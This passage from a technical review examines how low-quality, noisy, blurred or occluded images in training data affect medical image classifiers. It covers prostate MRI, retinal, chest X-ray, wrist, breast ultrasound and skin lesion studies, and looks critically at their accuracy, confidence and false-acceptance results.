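Tang and colleagues tested each model on sets of 60 cases, with ratios of high- to low-quality cases running from 14:1 to 2:1. Their accuracy figures therefore always blend the two kinds. If a model's accuracy is $A_H$ on high-quality cases and $A_L$ on low-quality ones, and a share $s$ of the test set is low-quality, its overall accuracy is

$$A=(1-s)A_H+sA_L$$

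Changing the ratio of good to poor scans from 14:1 to 2:1 raises the share of poor scans, $s$, from 6.7% to 33.3%. If a model is right on 80% of good scans and 60% of poor ones, its overall accuracy would drop only from 78.7% to 73.3%. When overall accuracy is plotted against $s$, a level line means the model does about equally well on both kinds of scan, and a rising line means it does better on the poor ones.

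For the exact PI-RADS score, both the mixed model and the high-quality model lost accuracy as the image quality of the test set fell, and the high-quality model lost it faster. For Gleason scores, the mixed model's accuracy stayed fairly level, while the other two models did well mainly on the kind of scan they had trained on. Both results fit the simple explanation that a network reads poor scans better after training on some.

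The results differed between the two remaining tasks. For a score of at least 3, the high-quality model's performance stayed stable and was better than the mixed model's at most ratios. For a score of at least 4, the high-quality model got worse as low-quality cases were added, while the mixed model improved.

Tang and colleagues conclude that low-quality training data weakened the network's features in the first of these tasks and made the network more robust in the second. They also suggest that a score of 4 or more depends on coarse texture that remains visible in poor images, whereas Gleason grading depends on fine detail. They did not test either explanation, and the suggestion about fine detail is inconclusive because mixed training helped with Gleason scores too.

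The reversal is odd because the two tasks use the same scans and the same scores, and only cases with a score of exactly 3 change sides. Perhaps these borderline cases are hard to tell from normal ones on a low-quality scan, so training on such scans of them does a network more harm than good. The balance of scores might also differ between good and bad scans, in which case a model could gain accuracy on bad scans by favouring their most common score. Tang and colleagues do not give the scores by quality group. With so few low-quality cases, chance is at least as good an explanation.

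### The test set that could not be filled

Training used 16 of the 31 low-quality cases, which left 15 for testing. A test set of 60 cases with a 5:1 ratio of other cases to low-quality ones needs 10 low-quality cases. At 2:1 it needs 20, five more than were available.

Tang and colleagues do not explain how they filled the gap. They may have drawn some cases more than once, or used a smaller test set, such as 15 low-quality and 30 high-quality cases, which would also give a 2:1 ratio. Or they may have used a different test set for each model. All 31 low-quality cases were available for testing the high-quality model, because it had trained on none of them, but then the models would not have been tested on the same scans. It would be worst if some training cases got back into the test set, because that would favour the models trained on them.

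The question affects one of the main findings. The mixed model was significantly better than the high-quality model at predicting a score of at least 4 only at 2:1, the one ratio that did not have enough cases.

The significance tests are also weaker than they look. Tang and colleagues drew five test sets for each ratio and compared the models across them. Any two draws of 10 cases from the same 15 must share at least five, so the five results are far from independent, and their spread understates the uncertainty about new patients. A model that got 12 of the 15 low-quality cases right would have a measured accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%.

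The poor results of the low-quality model are hard to interpret for a similar reason. That model was trained on 16 distinct cases, while the others had at least 180. Tang and colleagues attribute the results to lost information and learned artefacts. They report that the benefit of starting from a pretrained network fell from 12.55% in average accuracy with high-quality data to 8.34% with mixed data and −0.31% with low-quality data alone. But a model fine-tuned on 16 good scans might also have done badly. They did not train one, so the effect of quality cannot be separated from the effect of having very few patients.

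The study gives some support to including poor scans in training when the clinic will produce them. But none of the models could decline to answer, so the study doesn't measure how often a model diagnoses a scan it should refuse.

### Leaving unreadable retinal photographs out

Studies of retinal photographs address the question more directly, because the large public datasets contain thousands of unreadable images labelled with a diagnosis. In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) tried to reproduce a well-known retinopathy algorithm published by Gulshan and colleagues in 2016. They used 57,146 EyePACS photographs for training and validation. Every photograph in the collection had a retinopathy grade, even those out of focus or nearly black.

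Voets graded the quality of all the photographs himself, following the original study's instructions, and judged 19.9% of them ungradable. The researchers worried that a network might base its predictions on features of the ungradable images, a form of shortcut learning, so they trained one version on all the images and another on only the gradable ones. They did not find a significant difference in performance.

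This comparison included many unreadable images and kept the network and training method the same, which are clear strengths. Removing a fifth of the images also shrinks the training set, from about 45,700 to 36,600 if the share of ungradable images was the same throughout. This probably had little effect on performance, because Gulshan and colleagues had found that it levelled off at around 40,000 images.

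The quality grades are less certain. Voets is not an ophthalmologist, and no second person checked his grades. The researchers assume that non-experts can grade quality reliably, but they also cite an estimate that 25% of the same collection is ungradable. He may have removed some readable images and kept some unreadable ones.

A study can also find no change in overall performance when performance on a subgroup has changed. If a fifth of the test images are unreadable, a five-point change in accuracy on those images changes overall accuracy by only one point. Voets and colleagues do not report separate results for unreadable images.

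The original algorithm had an output for whether an image was fully gradable, alongside its outputs for disease. The reproduced version had only one output, for moderate or worse retinopathy, so it gave every unreadable image a disease score no matter how the researchers trained it. They did not examine how confident those scores were.

### A loss function that discourages confidence on blurred images

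Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBlur*, ran a similar filtering experiment with a network that had some protection against guessing. They blurred copies of EyePACS photographs until the blood vessels disappeared. The network had five outputs, one for each grade of retinopathy, and was trained to assign each grade a probability of 0.2 when shown a blurred copy. Original photographs kept their normal grades. This was meant to stop the network from using the background, so that it would work better with unfamiliar cameras and in other hospitals.

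They then sorted the original photographs into "good", "usable" and "reject" with a method based on the work of Fu and colleagues, removed the "reject" group and trained the network again. The table gives its accuracy on three outside datasets and on two cameras that it had not seen in training:

| Test images | Trained on all qualities | "Reject" images removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
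| Messidor-1 | 62.9% | 66.0% | +3.1 |
| Messidor-2 | 74.9% | 73.7% | −1.2 |
| APTOS | 68.0% | 65.7% | −2.3 |
| Average of the three datasets | 68.6% | 68.5% | −0.1 |
| Camera D | 81.8% | 82.5% | +0.7 |
| Camera E | 83.3% | 83.5% | +0.2 |
| Average of the two cameras | 82.6% | 83.0% | +0.4 |

Filtering made almost no difference on average across the three datasets, because a gain on one offset losses on the other two. The gain and losses are larger than the run-to-run variation that Kanagalingam and colleagues report for the unfiltered model (at most 0.75 points on these datasets). They don't report this variation for the filtered model, so it is hard to know whether a second filtered run would show the same pattern.

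They credit the loss function, which they believe automatically handles the effect of low-quality images. To show this, they would have needed to repeat the filtering experiment with an ordinary loss and find that poor images did harm. Voets and colleagues had in effect run that experiment on the same collection, and they found no significant harm either. The simpler explanation is that unreadable photographs have little effect on average accuracy in a large retinal dataset, whichever loss the developer uses.

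The blurred copies could still affect acceptance. A network that learned their target perfectly would give each one a confidence of 20%, and almost any confidence threshold would reject it. But real "reject" photographs kept their retinopathy grades in the unfiltered training set, so the network learned to give low confidence for artificial blur and a diagnosis for real blur. It may be able to tell the two apart, since many real "reject" photographs still show some vessels. Kanagalingam and colleagues could have checked this by reporting confidence for each quality grade, but they reported only accuracy.

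Another of their experiments came even closer to a test of rejection. They trained with ordinary cross-entropy and made the blurred copies a sixth class, which amounts to a reject class. Average accuracy on the outside datasets was 65.5%, against 68.7% for the special loss. The results varied widely, with accuracy 11.6 points higher on Messidor-1 and 14.1 points lower on APTOS. The network may sometimes have chosen the sixth class for a real photograph, which would make some of its errors false rejections. The published figures do not include a count of those choices, which would have shown how well the class worked on real "reject" images.

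Kanagalingam and colleagues also conclude that a developer does not need quality labels to get strong performance. That may be true of accuracy on the datasets they used, but nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate without quality labels.

### Removing chest X-rays that confuse the models

Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Automated detection of poor-quality data*. When they removed about 200 "noisy" chest X-rays, a pneumonia classifier became more accurate. Several of the researchers worked for Presagen, which developed the removal method.

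They describe noisy data as images that contain too little information to match any label, such as out-of-focus ones. Their method trains several kinds of network on different parts of the dataset, has all of them classify every image, and counts how often they reproduce its existing label. If nearly all succeed, the method treats the label as correct, and if nearly all fail, it treats the label as a mistake. An image counts as noisy if the networks succeed about half the time. The method does not measure focus or any other visible defect.

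Dakka and colleagues applied this to 5,856 X-rays of children, each labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The method flagged about 3% as noisy and none as mislabelled. They then gave a radiologist 100 noisy and 100 correctly labelled X-rays in random order, without the labels. The radiologist's agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.65 for the correctly labelled images and 0.05 for the noisy ones, barely better than chance.

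The flagged X-rays were difficult for people as well as networks, but they may not have been bad X-rays. Among the noisy images labelled pneumonia, 35 of 49 showed the viral form, compared with 13 of 52 among the correctly labelled ones. There is no obvious reason why poor technique would affect images of viral pneumonia more often. More likely, viral pneumonia often looks less distinct, and the method flagged sharp images of subtle disease along with any blurred ones.

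Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in skin images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, they trained 25 networks on ISIC 2019, a standard collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. They then gave dermatologists 190 images that the networks had consistently misclassified and 80 that they had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the labels was 0.08 on the misclassified images and 0.61 on the others, much like the radiologist's. They had trouble with only 18 of the 270 images because of blur or low quality. Even if all 18 were among the misclassified images, they would make up less than a tenth of that group. Cino and colleagues name image quality as a primary driver of the failures, but this count suggests that most images on which networks fail have no obvious defect. It also shows that skin classifiers learn from some blurred images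 even when nobody deliberately includes them.

### How much the X-ray result shows

After the difficult images were removed, the pneumonia classifier reached 95% accuracy, compared with the 92% other researchers had reported for the same dataset. In an announcement reported by Imaging Technology News (2020), Presagen claimed that removing these images improved accuracy by more than 10% on a separate test set.

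That effect is surprisingly large for so few images, and one possible reason is how developers choose a final model. They usually save many versions of a network during training and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is training data held back for this purpose. If the validation set contains images that the network can classify correctly only by chance, a version can score best by luck and then do worse on the test set. Removing those images would make the choice more reliable, even if they had not taught the network anything wrong. Dakka and colleagues did find that removal narrowed the gap between the version they chose and the version that would have scored best on the test set.

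The test set was also not entirely separate from the removal, because Dakka and colleagues ran the method on all 5,856 images, including the 624 test images. If they pooled the training and test images, the networks that voted on which training images to drop had learned from the test images and their labels.

In the same paper, an experiment tested how well models predicted pregnancy from photographs of embryos, using a cleaning method that mainly removed images with doubtful labels. Cleaning the training set raised accuracy from 59.7% to 61.1% on the original test set and from 73.5% to 77.1% on a cleaned one. Cleaning the test set added about 14 to 16 points, several times as much as cleaning the training set. For the retinal experiment, Kanagalingam and colleagues state that they kept only "good" and "usable" images for training and testing. If this included the images used for the camera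 results, some of the small gain there may come from an easier test.

The X-ray and retinal results can both be right. Voets and colleagues removed photographs because of how they looked, but many of these may still have been easy to classify. Dakka and colleagues removed images that their networks could not classify consistently, which identifies harmful training examples more directly but is a poor way to find bad images. The X-ray dataset was also much smaller, so each confusing image had more influence.

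The X-ray classifier could not withhold a diagnosis, and Dakka and colleagues did not measure its behaviour on unreadable X-rays. They propose using their method to send difficult images to a doctor, but the method as they describe it compares the networks' answers with a known label, which a new patient's X-ray does not have. A clinic could instead measure how much the networks' answers differ from one another, but that would be a different test with its own error rates.

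### Why equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

None of these studies reports a false acceptance rate, and models with similar accuracy can accept different numbers of unreadable images.

Suppose two retinal classifiers give every readable healthy eye a disease probability below 5%, and every readable diseased eye a probability above 50%. One classifier trained on some unreadable images, and it gives each new unreadable image a probability of 6%, the disease rate among such images in its training set. The other trained only on readable images, and it gives each unreadable image 20%. Both rank the unreadable images above every readable healthy eye and below every readable diseased one, so they have the same AUC. They also have the same accuracy if the cut-off for disease is 50%.

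With a 90% confidence threshold, however, the first classifier accepts every unreadable image as healthy, a false acceptance rate of 100%. The second classifier rejects them all because its confidence is 80%, which is below the threshold.

The result could reverse if the unreadable training images had a higher disease rate and the classifier that had never seen such images was overconfident about them. The filtering experiments measure only AUC or accuracy, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

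A suitable experiment would keep the readable training images fixed and add unreadable ones in steps, for example until they made up 5%, 10% and 20% of the set. Each unreadable image would keep its diagnosis from the source data. The researchers would then set each model's confidence threshold so that all the models wrongly refuse the same share of readable images, say 5%, and compare how many unreadable images each model accepts. Otherwise, a model could look safer only because it refuses more images, readable or not.

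Most of the materials for this experiment already exist. The EyePACS photographs are public, and Voets and colleagues released their code and quality grades. Their test set has 8,790 images. If a fifth are ungradable, about 1,700 images would be available for measuring false acceptance, enough to estimate the rate to within two or three percentage points. The quality grades would be the weakest part because they came from a single non-expert, so retinal specialists would first need to confirm that the ungradable images are unreadable for retinopathy.

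## Experiments that add noise, blur or darkness to training images

A developer who makes poor images by damaging good ones can choose the type and strength of the defect. Each damaged copy keeps the original's diagnosis, which remains correct even when the defect is strong enough to make the image unreadable.

### How a program damages an image

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the damaged value is

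$$x'=\text{clip}(x+\delta),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The random number $\delta$ comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. "Clip" changes results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

Poisson noise imitates the random variation in how many particles of light or X-rays reach a pixel. If a pixel receives $n$ particles on average, the count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. The noise is therefore 1% of the signal at 10,000 particles and 10% at 100.

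Speckle is the grain in ultrasound images caused by interference between returning echoes. *FSS-Net* (2026), a study of carotid artery scans, simulates it with random numbers whose variance rises with pixel brightness. The noise settings range from 28.82 to 19.28 decibels. These are probably signal-to-noise ratios, in which case the strongest setting has nine times the noise power of the weakest.

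Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and averaging over a wider area makes the blur stronger. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features*, a study of breast ultrasound, uses blurring to imitate poor focus and movement.

Programs darken an image by multiplying every pixel value by a number below one. This loses little information, because dividing by the same number restores the image apart from rounding errors. A real underexposed X-ray is also noisier relative to its signal, because fewer photons reach each pixel, so an image that has only been darkened is easier to read than a real one.

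A common measure of the total damage is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original and damaged pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6 has an MSE of 36 and a PSNR of about 32.6 decibels. A higher PSNR means less damage.

### What the method controls and what it leaves out

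Real low-quality images differ from good ones in many ways at once. For example, *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models* (Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2022) reports that skin classifiers trained on photographs from one standard camera beat one trained on photographs from many devices, but the photographs also came from different collections. Damaging images artificially changes only the image and keeps the patients and labels fixed. Experts could also read the damaged copies to find the level of damage at which the diagnosis stops being visible, which would separate poor but readable images from unreadable ones without relying on old quality grades.

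Degrading images at random breaks the link between poor image quality and disease. A network trained on these images is less likely to learn blur as a shortcut to a diagnosis, but testing it on such images cannot reveal a shortcut it learned from other data.

Adding artificial defects to training images leaves out defects that nobody has programmed, such as a finger over the lens, and combinations of defects that occur in practice. Mild noise or blur also cannot turn an on-target image into an off-target one.

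### Wrist X-rays at rising levels of damage

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, studied fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They took a network already trained on 9,533 X-rays, trained it further on 5,286 others, and tested it on 640. They damaged only copies of the test images. They recommend training on damaged X-rays as well, but they did not retrain a network that way, so the study has no before-and-after comparison and does not measure any loss of accuracy on clean images.

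The paper reports accuracy, precision (the share of "fracture" answers that are right) and recall (the share of fractures found). Together these imply 295 fractured and 345 normal wrists in the test set, and the following errors at the strongest setting of each kind of damage:

| Test images | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
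| Blur, σ = 3 pixels | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Grey Gaussian noise, SD 6 | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| Coloured Gaussian noise, SD 6 | 82.2% | 37 | 77 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
| Strongest local contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

Answering "normal" every time would be 53.9% accurate, so in every row the network was still using some information from the images. Blur, noise, compression and shrinking made it report fractures in healthy wrists. Contrast enhancement, a standard way to make X-rays easier for people to read, instead made it miss nearly half of the real fractures.

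Lin and colleagues describe the network as clinically robust at finding fractures because its recall mostly held up, but its false alarms weaken that interpretation. On the shrunken X-rays, it found 270 of 295 fractures, one more than on the undamaged ones, while also classifying 45% of the healthy wrists as broken. Some of the stable recall must therefore come from a bias towards predicting "fracture".

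Accuracy depended on the type of damage, even when PSNR was similar. At about 34 to 35 decibels, accuracy was 89.4% after mild shrinking, 85.5% with coloured noise, 81.7% with grey noise and 72.0% with blur. A fracture can be a thin line, and blur removes thin lines while changing most pixels only slightly. The effect of damage also depends on what is being diagnosed. The breast ultrasound study *A synergistic framework* located lesions, which are usually much larger than a crack in a bone, and its score fell by at most 1.47% under noise and blur. A developer therefore cannot use the same PSNR cutoff for readability in every diagnosis.

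Lin and colleagues also tested screenshots, which doctors sometimes share when they can't access the original file. Accuracy was 78.1% on 600-pixel-wide screenshots from one viewing program and 81.7% on X-rays the researchers shrank to the same width, so shrinking alone did not reproduce the full loss of accuracy.

The paper's one hint about uncertainty comes from a different way of converting the pixel values, which lowered accuracy by less than one point. The few images on which the network's answer changed already had close scores for the two diagnoses, so a confidence threshold could have caught them. But the damage from this conversion was almost invisible, and the images were still readable. No expert read the heavily damaged copies, so nobody knows how many the network should have refused.

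### Breast scans and the price of higher accuracy

In *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht, Uysal and colleagues (2026) compared a small network built for the study with Inception V3, which had already been trained on other images. They used a public set of 780 scans from 600 women, labelled normal, benign or malignant. They tested both networks on Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise at three strengths, first after training on clean images and then after training on the same noise as in the test.

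On clean images, Inception V3 was about 91% accurate and found 83% of the cancers, while the small network was 72% accurate and found 49%. At the strongest noise setting, the small network lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, and Inception V3 lost about 32 under Poisson noise. Speckle reduced accuracy less, but severe speckle lowered the share of cancers found.

Training on matching noise brought the small network from about 46% back to 72% under severe Gaussian noise, the study's largest gain (a relative increase of 56.5%). Inception V3 gained less under the same noise. But both networks found a smaller share of the cancers after this training than before.

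Part of that fall may be harmless for the small network. Severe noise had sometimes made it call more benign scans malignant, so it found a larger share of cancers without getting better at telling benign scans from malignant ones. Retraining may have removed this bias. Noise had the opposite effect on Inception V3, making it call more cancers benign, and noise training further reduced the share of cancers it detected. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered both retrained networks safer.

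The accuracy figures may overstate how well the networks perform on noisy scans, because the researchers entered the dataset's masks, which are drawings of the lesion's outline, as separate images. A mask's white shape on a black background may stay visible through noise that would hide a tumour in a scan. A woman's scan and its mask could also have been split up, with one in the training data and the other in the test data.

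### Does training on one kind of damage help with another?

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch, each on one distortion, to sort everyday photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on, but this training only occasionally improved performance on other distortions and sometimes worsened it.

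Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one of these two. Accuracy on the omitted noise was still only 11–14%, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

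Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training with Gaussian noise could improve accuracy on other kinds of image damage after all. They trained an existing network further, with noise added to half of the images, and tested it on photographs with 15 kinds of damage. At the best noise strength, $\sigma=0.5$, accuracy on photographs with damage other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

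Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, so noise strength may not explain the whole difference in results. Strength does seem to matter, though. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) reports only a minor gain on damaged pictures of handwritten digits after training with $\sigma=0.1$, while Rusak and colleagues reached about 92% accuracy on a similar test with tuned noise.

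*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) reports that performance on damaged images correlated strongly with how closely the damage resembled the altered images used in training. Several recent training methods lost much of their advantage when tested on damage chosen to look different from the standard benchmark.

Later work therefore qualifies the 2018 result but does not overturn it. Training on noise can help modestly with other defects, depending on the strength and type of noise. Applying the best setting from everyday photographs to X-rays would also be risky, because noise might hide a fracture at a much lower level than it hides a dog. That setting, $\sigma=0.5$, is a standard deviation of about 128 on the 0–255 scale, and the wrist network lost 15 points of accuracy at a standard deviation of 6.

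### What noise training does to confidence

The effect on confidence is easiest to calculate for an image that contains a single measurement. Suppose the measurement would be +1 for a diseased patient and −1 for a healthy one, but Gaussian noise changes it to $m$. If a share $q$ of patients have the disease, the correct disease probability $p$ follows from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{2m}{\sigma^2}$$

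The first term on the right is the base rate. The second is the evidence in the image, which shrinks as the noise grows.

A classifier trained only on clear images ($\sigma=0.5$) learns to multiply every measurement by 8. A second classifier, also trained on very noisy images ($\sigma=5$), can recognise them by their grain and multiplies their measurements by only 0.08. At this noise level, a typical measurement is around 5 or −5 and is almost entirely noise. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, even the best rule would be right only 58% of the time.

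| Disease rate | Training images | Confidence on a typical very noisy image | Very noisy images accepted at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Clear only | Almost 100%, for either diagnosis | 96% |
| 50% | Clear and noisy | 60%, for either diagnosis | 0% |
| 6% | Clear only | Almost 100%, for either diagnosis | 96% |
| 6% | Clear and noisy | 91% or 96%, both times for "healthy" | 94% |

Training on noisy images lowers the classifier's confidence on them, whether the disease is common or rare, because the classifier stops using noise as evidence. The confidence threshold then rejects the noisy images if the disease is common. If it is rare, nearly all of them still pass, because the base rate alone keeps confidence above the threshold.

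The same example shows that accuracy can rise while the share of disease detected falls. Without a threshold and with a 6% disease rate, the classifier trained on clear images classifies 60% of the very noisy images correctly and detects 55% of the diseased patients, while the classifier trained on noise classifies 94% correctly and detects no diseased patients. A weaker version of this effect could explain the missed cancers in the breast ultrasound experiment if benign scans outnumbered malignant ones.

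The effect on confidence also depends on the training target. Hein and colleagues lowered a network's confidence by training it to give every class equal probability when shown noise, the same target *AdvBlur* used for blurred retinas. Ordinary noise training keeps the diagnosis as the target, so its effect on confidence depends on how common each diagnosis is.

A developer can weight the loss to change how common each category effectively is. Geirhos and colleagues gave rare categories more weight, so that all 16 counted equally. For a photograph that noise had completely erased, the loss-minimising confidence was therefore 1/16, or about 6%, which almost any threshold would reject. The same weighting would turn a 6% disease rate into an effective 50%, if the rate is the same among unreadable images. However, the resulting scores are not real probabilities, and if the developer converts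 them back before applying the threshold, the confidence in "healthy" for an unreadable image returns to 94%.

Another common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one positive number to bring confidence closer to accuracy. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* (Wang, 2026) found that scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 0.180 to 0.150 on outside datasets, even without artificial noise. Scaling also cannot help a two-diagnosis classifier separate readable from unreadable images, because it leaves the images in the same order of confidence. At a matched false rejection rate, the classifier therefore accepts exactly the same images as before.

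### Surviving signal or a good guess

High accuracy on badly damaged images can mean that a network is using information people overlook. In a test by Geirhos and colleagues, a network correctly classified over 70% of strongly distorted photographs. The test had equal numbers of photographs from each of 16 categories, so always giving the same answer would have been right about 6% of the time. The network must therefore have used information that remained in the distorted photographs.

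The comparison with people is less conclusive. The networks outperformed observers who saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise that cut off further processing. Some of the photographs may have been readable to anyone who looked longer, and a radiologist can study a scan for minutes and adjust its contrast.

A network that is guessing can favour one answer whatever the image shows. Under strong uniform noise, a well-known network that had not been trained on noisy images answered "bottle" for almost every photograph, so its accuracy on bottles alone would have looked excellent. Geirhos and colleagues note that the frequency of each category in the training data does not fully explain these favourite answers. The favourites also changed with the distortion. Phase noise, which scrambles the positions of patterns in an image, produced "dog" or "bird" instead.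 The wrist network's lean towards "fracture" is consistent with this, since the most common label in its test set was "normal".

The ambiguity is worse in medicine because diagnoses are rarely equally common. Researchers can compare the classifier's accuracy with the score for always giving the most common answer, report results for each diagnosis separately, and keep increasing the damage until the image is blank. If accuracy settles at that score well before the image is blank, the classifier is probably giving the most common answer regardless of the image from then on.

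Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, ran a similar test on DNA, where one can calculate exactly how much noise removes the signal. They trained four kinds of classifier to match short DNA fragments to one of three viruses. They then changed each letter of the training fragments to a different letter with probability $r$, retrained the classifiers and tested them on fragments without these added changes. Accuracy fell steadily until $r$ was about 0.75 and then dropped sharply. From that point on, all four classifiers labeled almost every fragment "adenovirus".

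Karr and Ruane had not foreseen the sudden drop, but arithmetic explains where it occurs. If a changed DNA letter is equally likely to become any of the other three, then at $r=0.75$ every position has a 25% chance of holding each of the four letters, whatever the virus. The training fragments are then random noise, unrelated to their labels. The classifiers did not default to adenovirus simply because it was the most common label, since it had 1,966 fragments and the virus that causes COVID-19 had 1,996.

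### Should a detector flag what the classifier can handle?

After noise training, a detector may flag fewer noisy images. Whether this is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. In full-spectrum detection, the detector should accept any image that shows a known diagnosis, even if it looks unusual, and flag only new content. In model-specific detection, it should accept the images that the classifier gets right and flag those it gets wrong. If the classifier diagnoses noisy images correctly after training, a model-specific detector should stop flagging them.

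An unreadable scan can pass under either rule, because its true class is still a known diagnosis and the classifier may guess it correctly. Neither rule depends on whether the image still contains the evidence for a diagnosis.

Some training methods could make unreadable images harder to detect. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) adds a loss term that rewards the network for representing a clean image and its noisy copy in similar ways. This helps as long as the noise leaves the diagnosis visible. If the noise is strong enough to hide it, the same term trains the network to represent unreadable images like readable ones. The match cannot be perfect, because an unreadable image no longer shows which original it came from. But a detector that measures how far an image's representation is from those of the training images may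 be unable to separate the two groups.

Agreement between several classifiers does not reliably show that they work. In the DNA experiments, agreement between the four classifiers often fell as the training data got worse, then rose again. By then the classifiers could barely tell the viruses apart, and they agreed because they all gave the same default answer.

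## Experiments with images from which the diagnostic target is missing

A noisy or blurred image may still contain traces of disease that people overlook. Covering the diseased structure with a solid black patch removes them. If a network trained on covered images can still predict the diagnosis for new patients, it must be using the rest of the image or the patch itself. Researchers have tried this with images of skin lesions, chests and eyes. The covered images kept their original diagnostic labels, so these experiments closely resemble training on a dataset that still contains off-target images.

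### Skin images without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used close-up images of melanomas and benign lesions. Of these, 2,594 came from the ISIC Archive and 872 from the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blackened the lesion but left its outline visible. They then covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but not the size. Finally, they enlarged each rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. At each step they trained a new network and tested it on images altered in the same way.

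Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, list the AUCs and add a version in which they replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training images:

| Visible to the network | ISIC | ISIC, background replaced | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | Same, background replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
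| Lesion black, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Black rectangle over lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

With most of the image hidden, including the entire lesion, the network still reached an AUC of 0.711, far above chance. When the researchers made the images completely black, the AUC fell to chance level, 0.50, as it should. They point out that 157 dermatologists averaged 0.67 on complete images in another study, but those dermatologists saw a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is loose.

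The black rectangle covering the lesion gave the model some information about the diagnosis. In the bottom row, where the background has been replaced, the images differ only in the rectangle's size and position, yet the AUC is still 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on Atlas. The size was a clue because melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, and the largest lesions needed a rectangle of more than 250 pixels. The position also showed where the lesion lay in the frame.

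The rest of the signal came from the surrounding skin and whatever else was in the picture. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven possible clues by hand, including rulers, hair, ink marks and dark corners, but none correlated strongly with malignancy. A network might combine several weak clues, but the researchers think it more likely that the images contain subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. They also accept that the skin around a lesion may hold legitimate information.

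The networks may have relied on such clues even when the lesion was visible. For the Atlas lesions rated hardest to diagnose, Bissoto and colleagues found that covering the lesion had little effect on the results.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Researchers trained many early COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays pooled from several collections. The COVID-19 images came from one repository, while the healthy and pneumonia images came from older datasets. One study combined 50 COVID-19 X-rays from that repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays and reported 98% accuracy. A network could do well on this test by distinguishing children from adults, or by detecting differences in contrast between the collections.

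Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels, blackened a central square of 300 by 300 pixels, and trained the network on the resulting images. The AUCs for separating the COVID-19 repository from each of three other collections were 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993.

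This network was trained to identify which collection an image came from, not to diagnose COVID-19. But if every COVID-19 image comes from one collection and every other image comes from elsewhere, each image has the same label in both tasks. A classifier trained on those images to detect COVID-19 could therefore get the same scores with the lungs covered.

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from all others, again with the lungs covered. This time they held one collection of non-COVID images out of training and tested on it. The AUC fell to 0.68 or 0.62 for two of the collections and to between 0.36 and 0.42 for the third. If the networks had been using a sign of COVID-19 at the edge of the X-ray, changing the source of the non-COVID images should have mattered much less.

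These networks also labelled nearly all the test images as COVID-19, although at most about a third of the training images had that label. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the COVID-19 repository had no distinctive look because doctors all over the world had contributed to it. The networks could have learned to recognise the other collections and to label everything else as COVID-19. An unfamiliar image would then get the diagnosis of the most varied group, even if another group had more training images.

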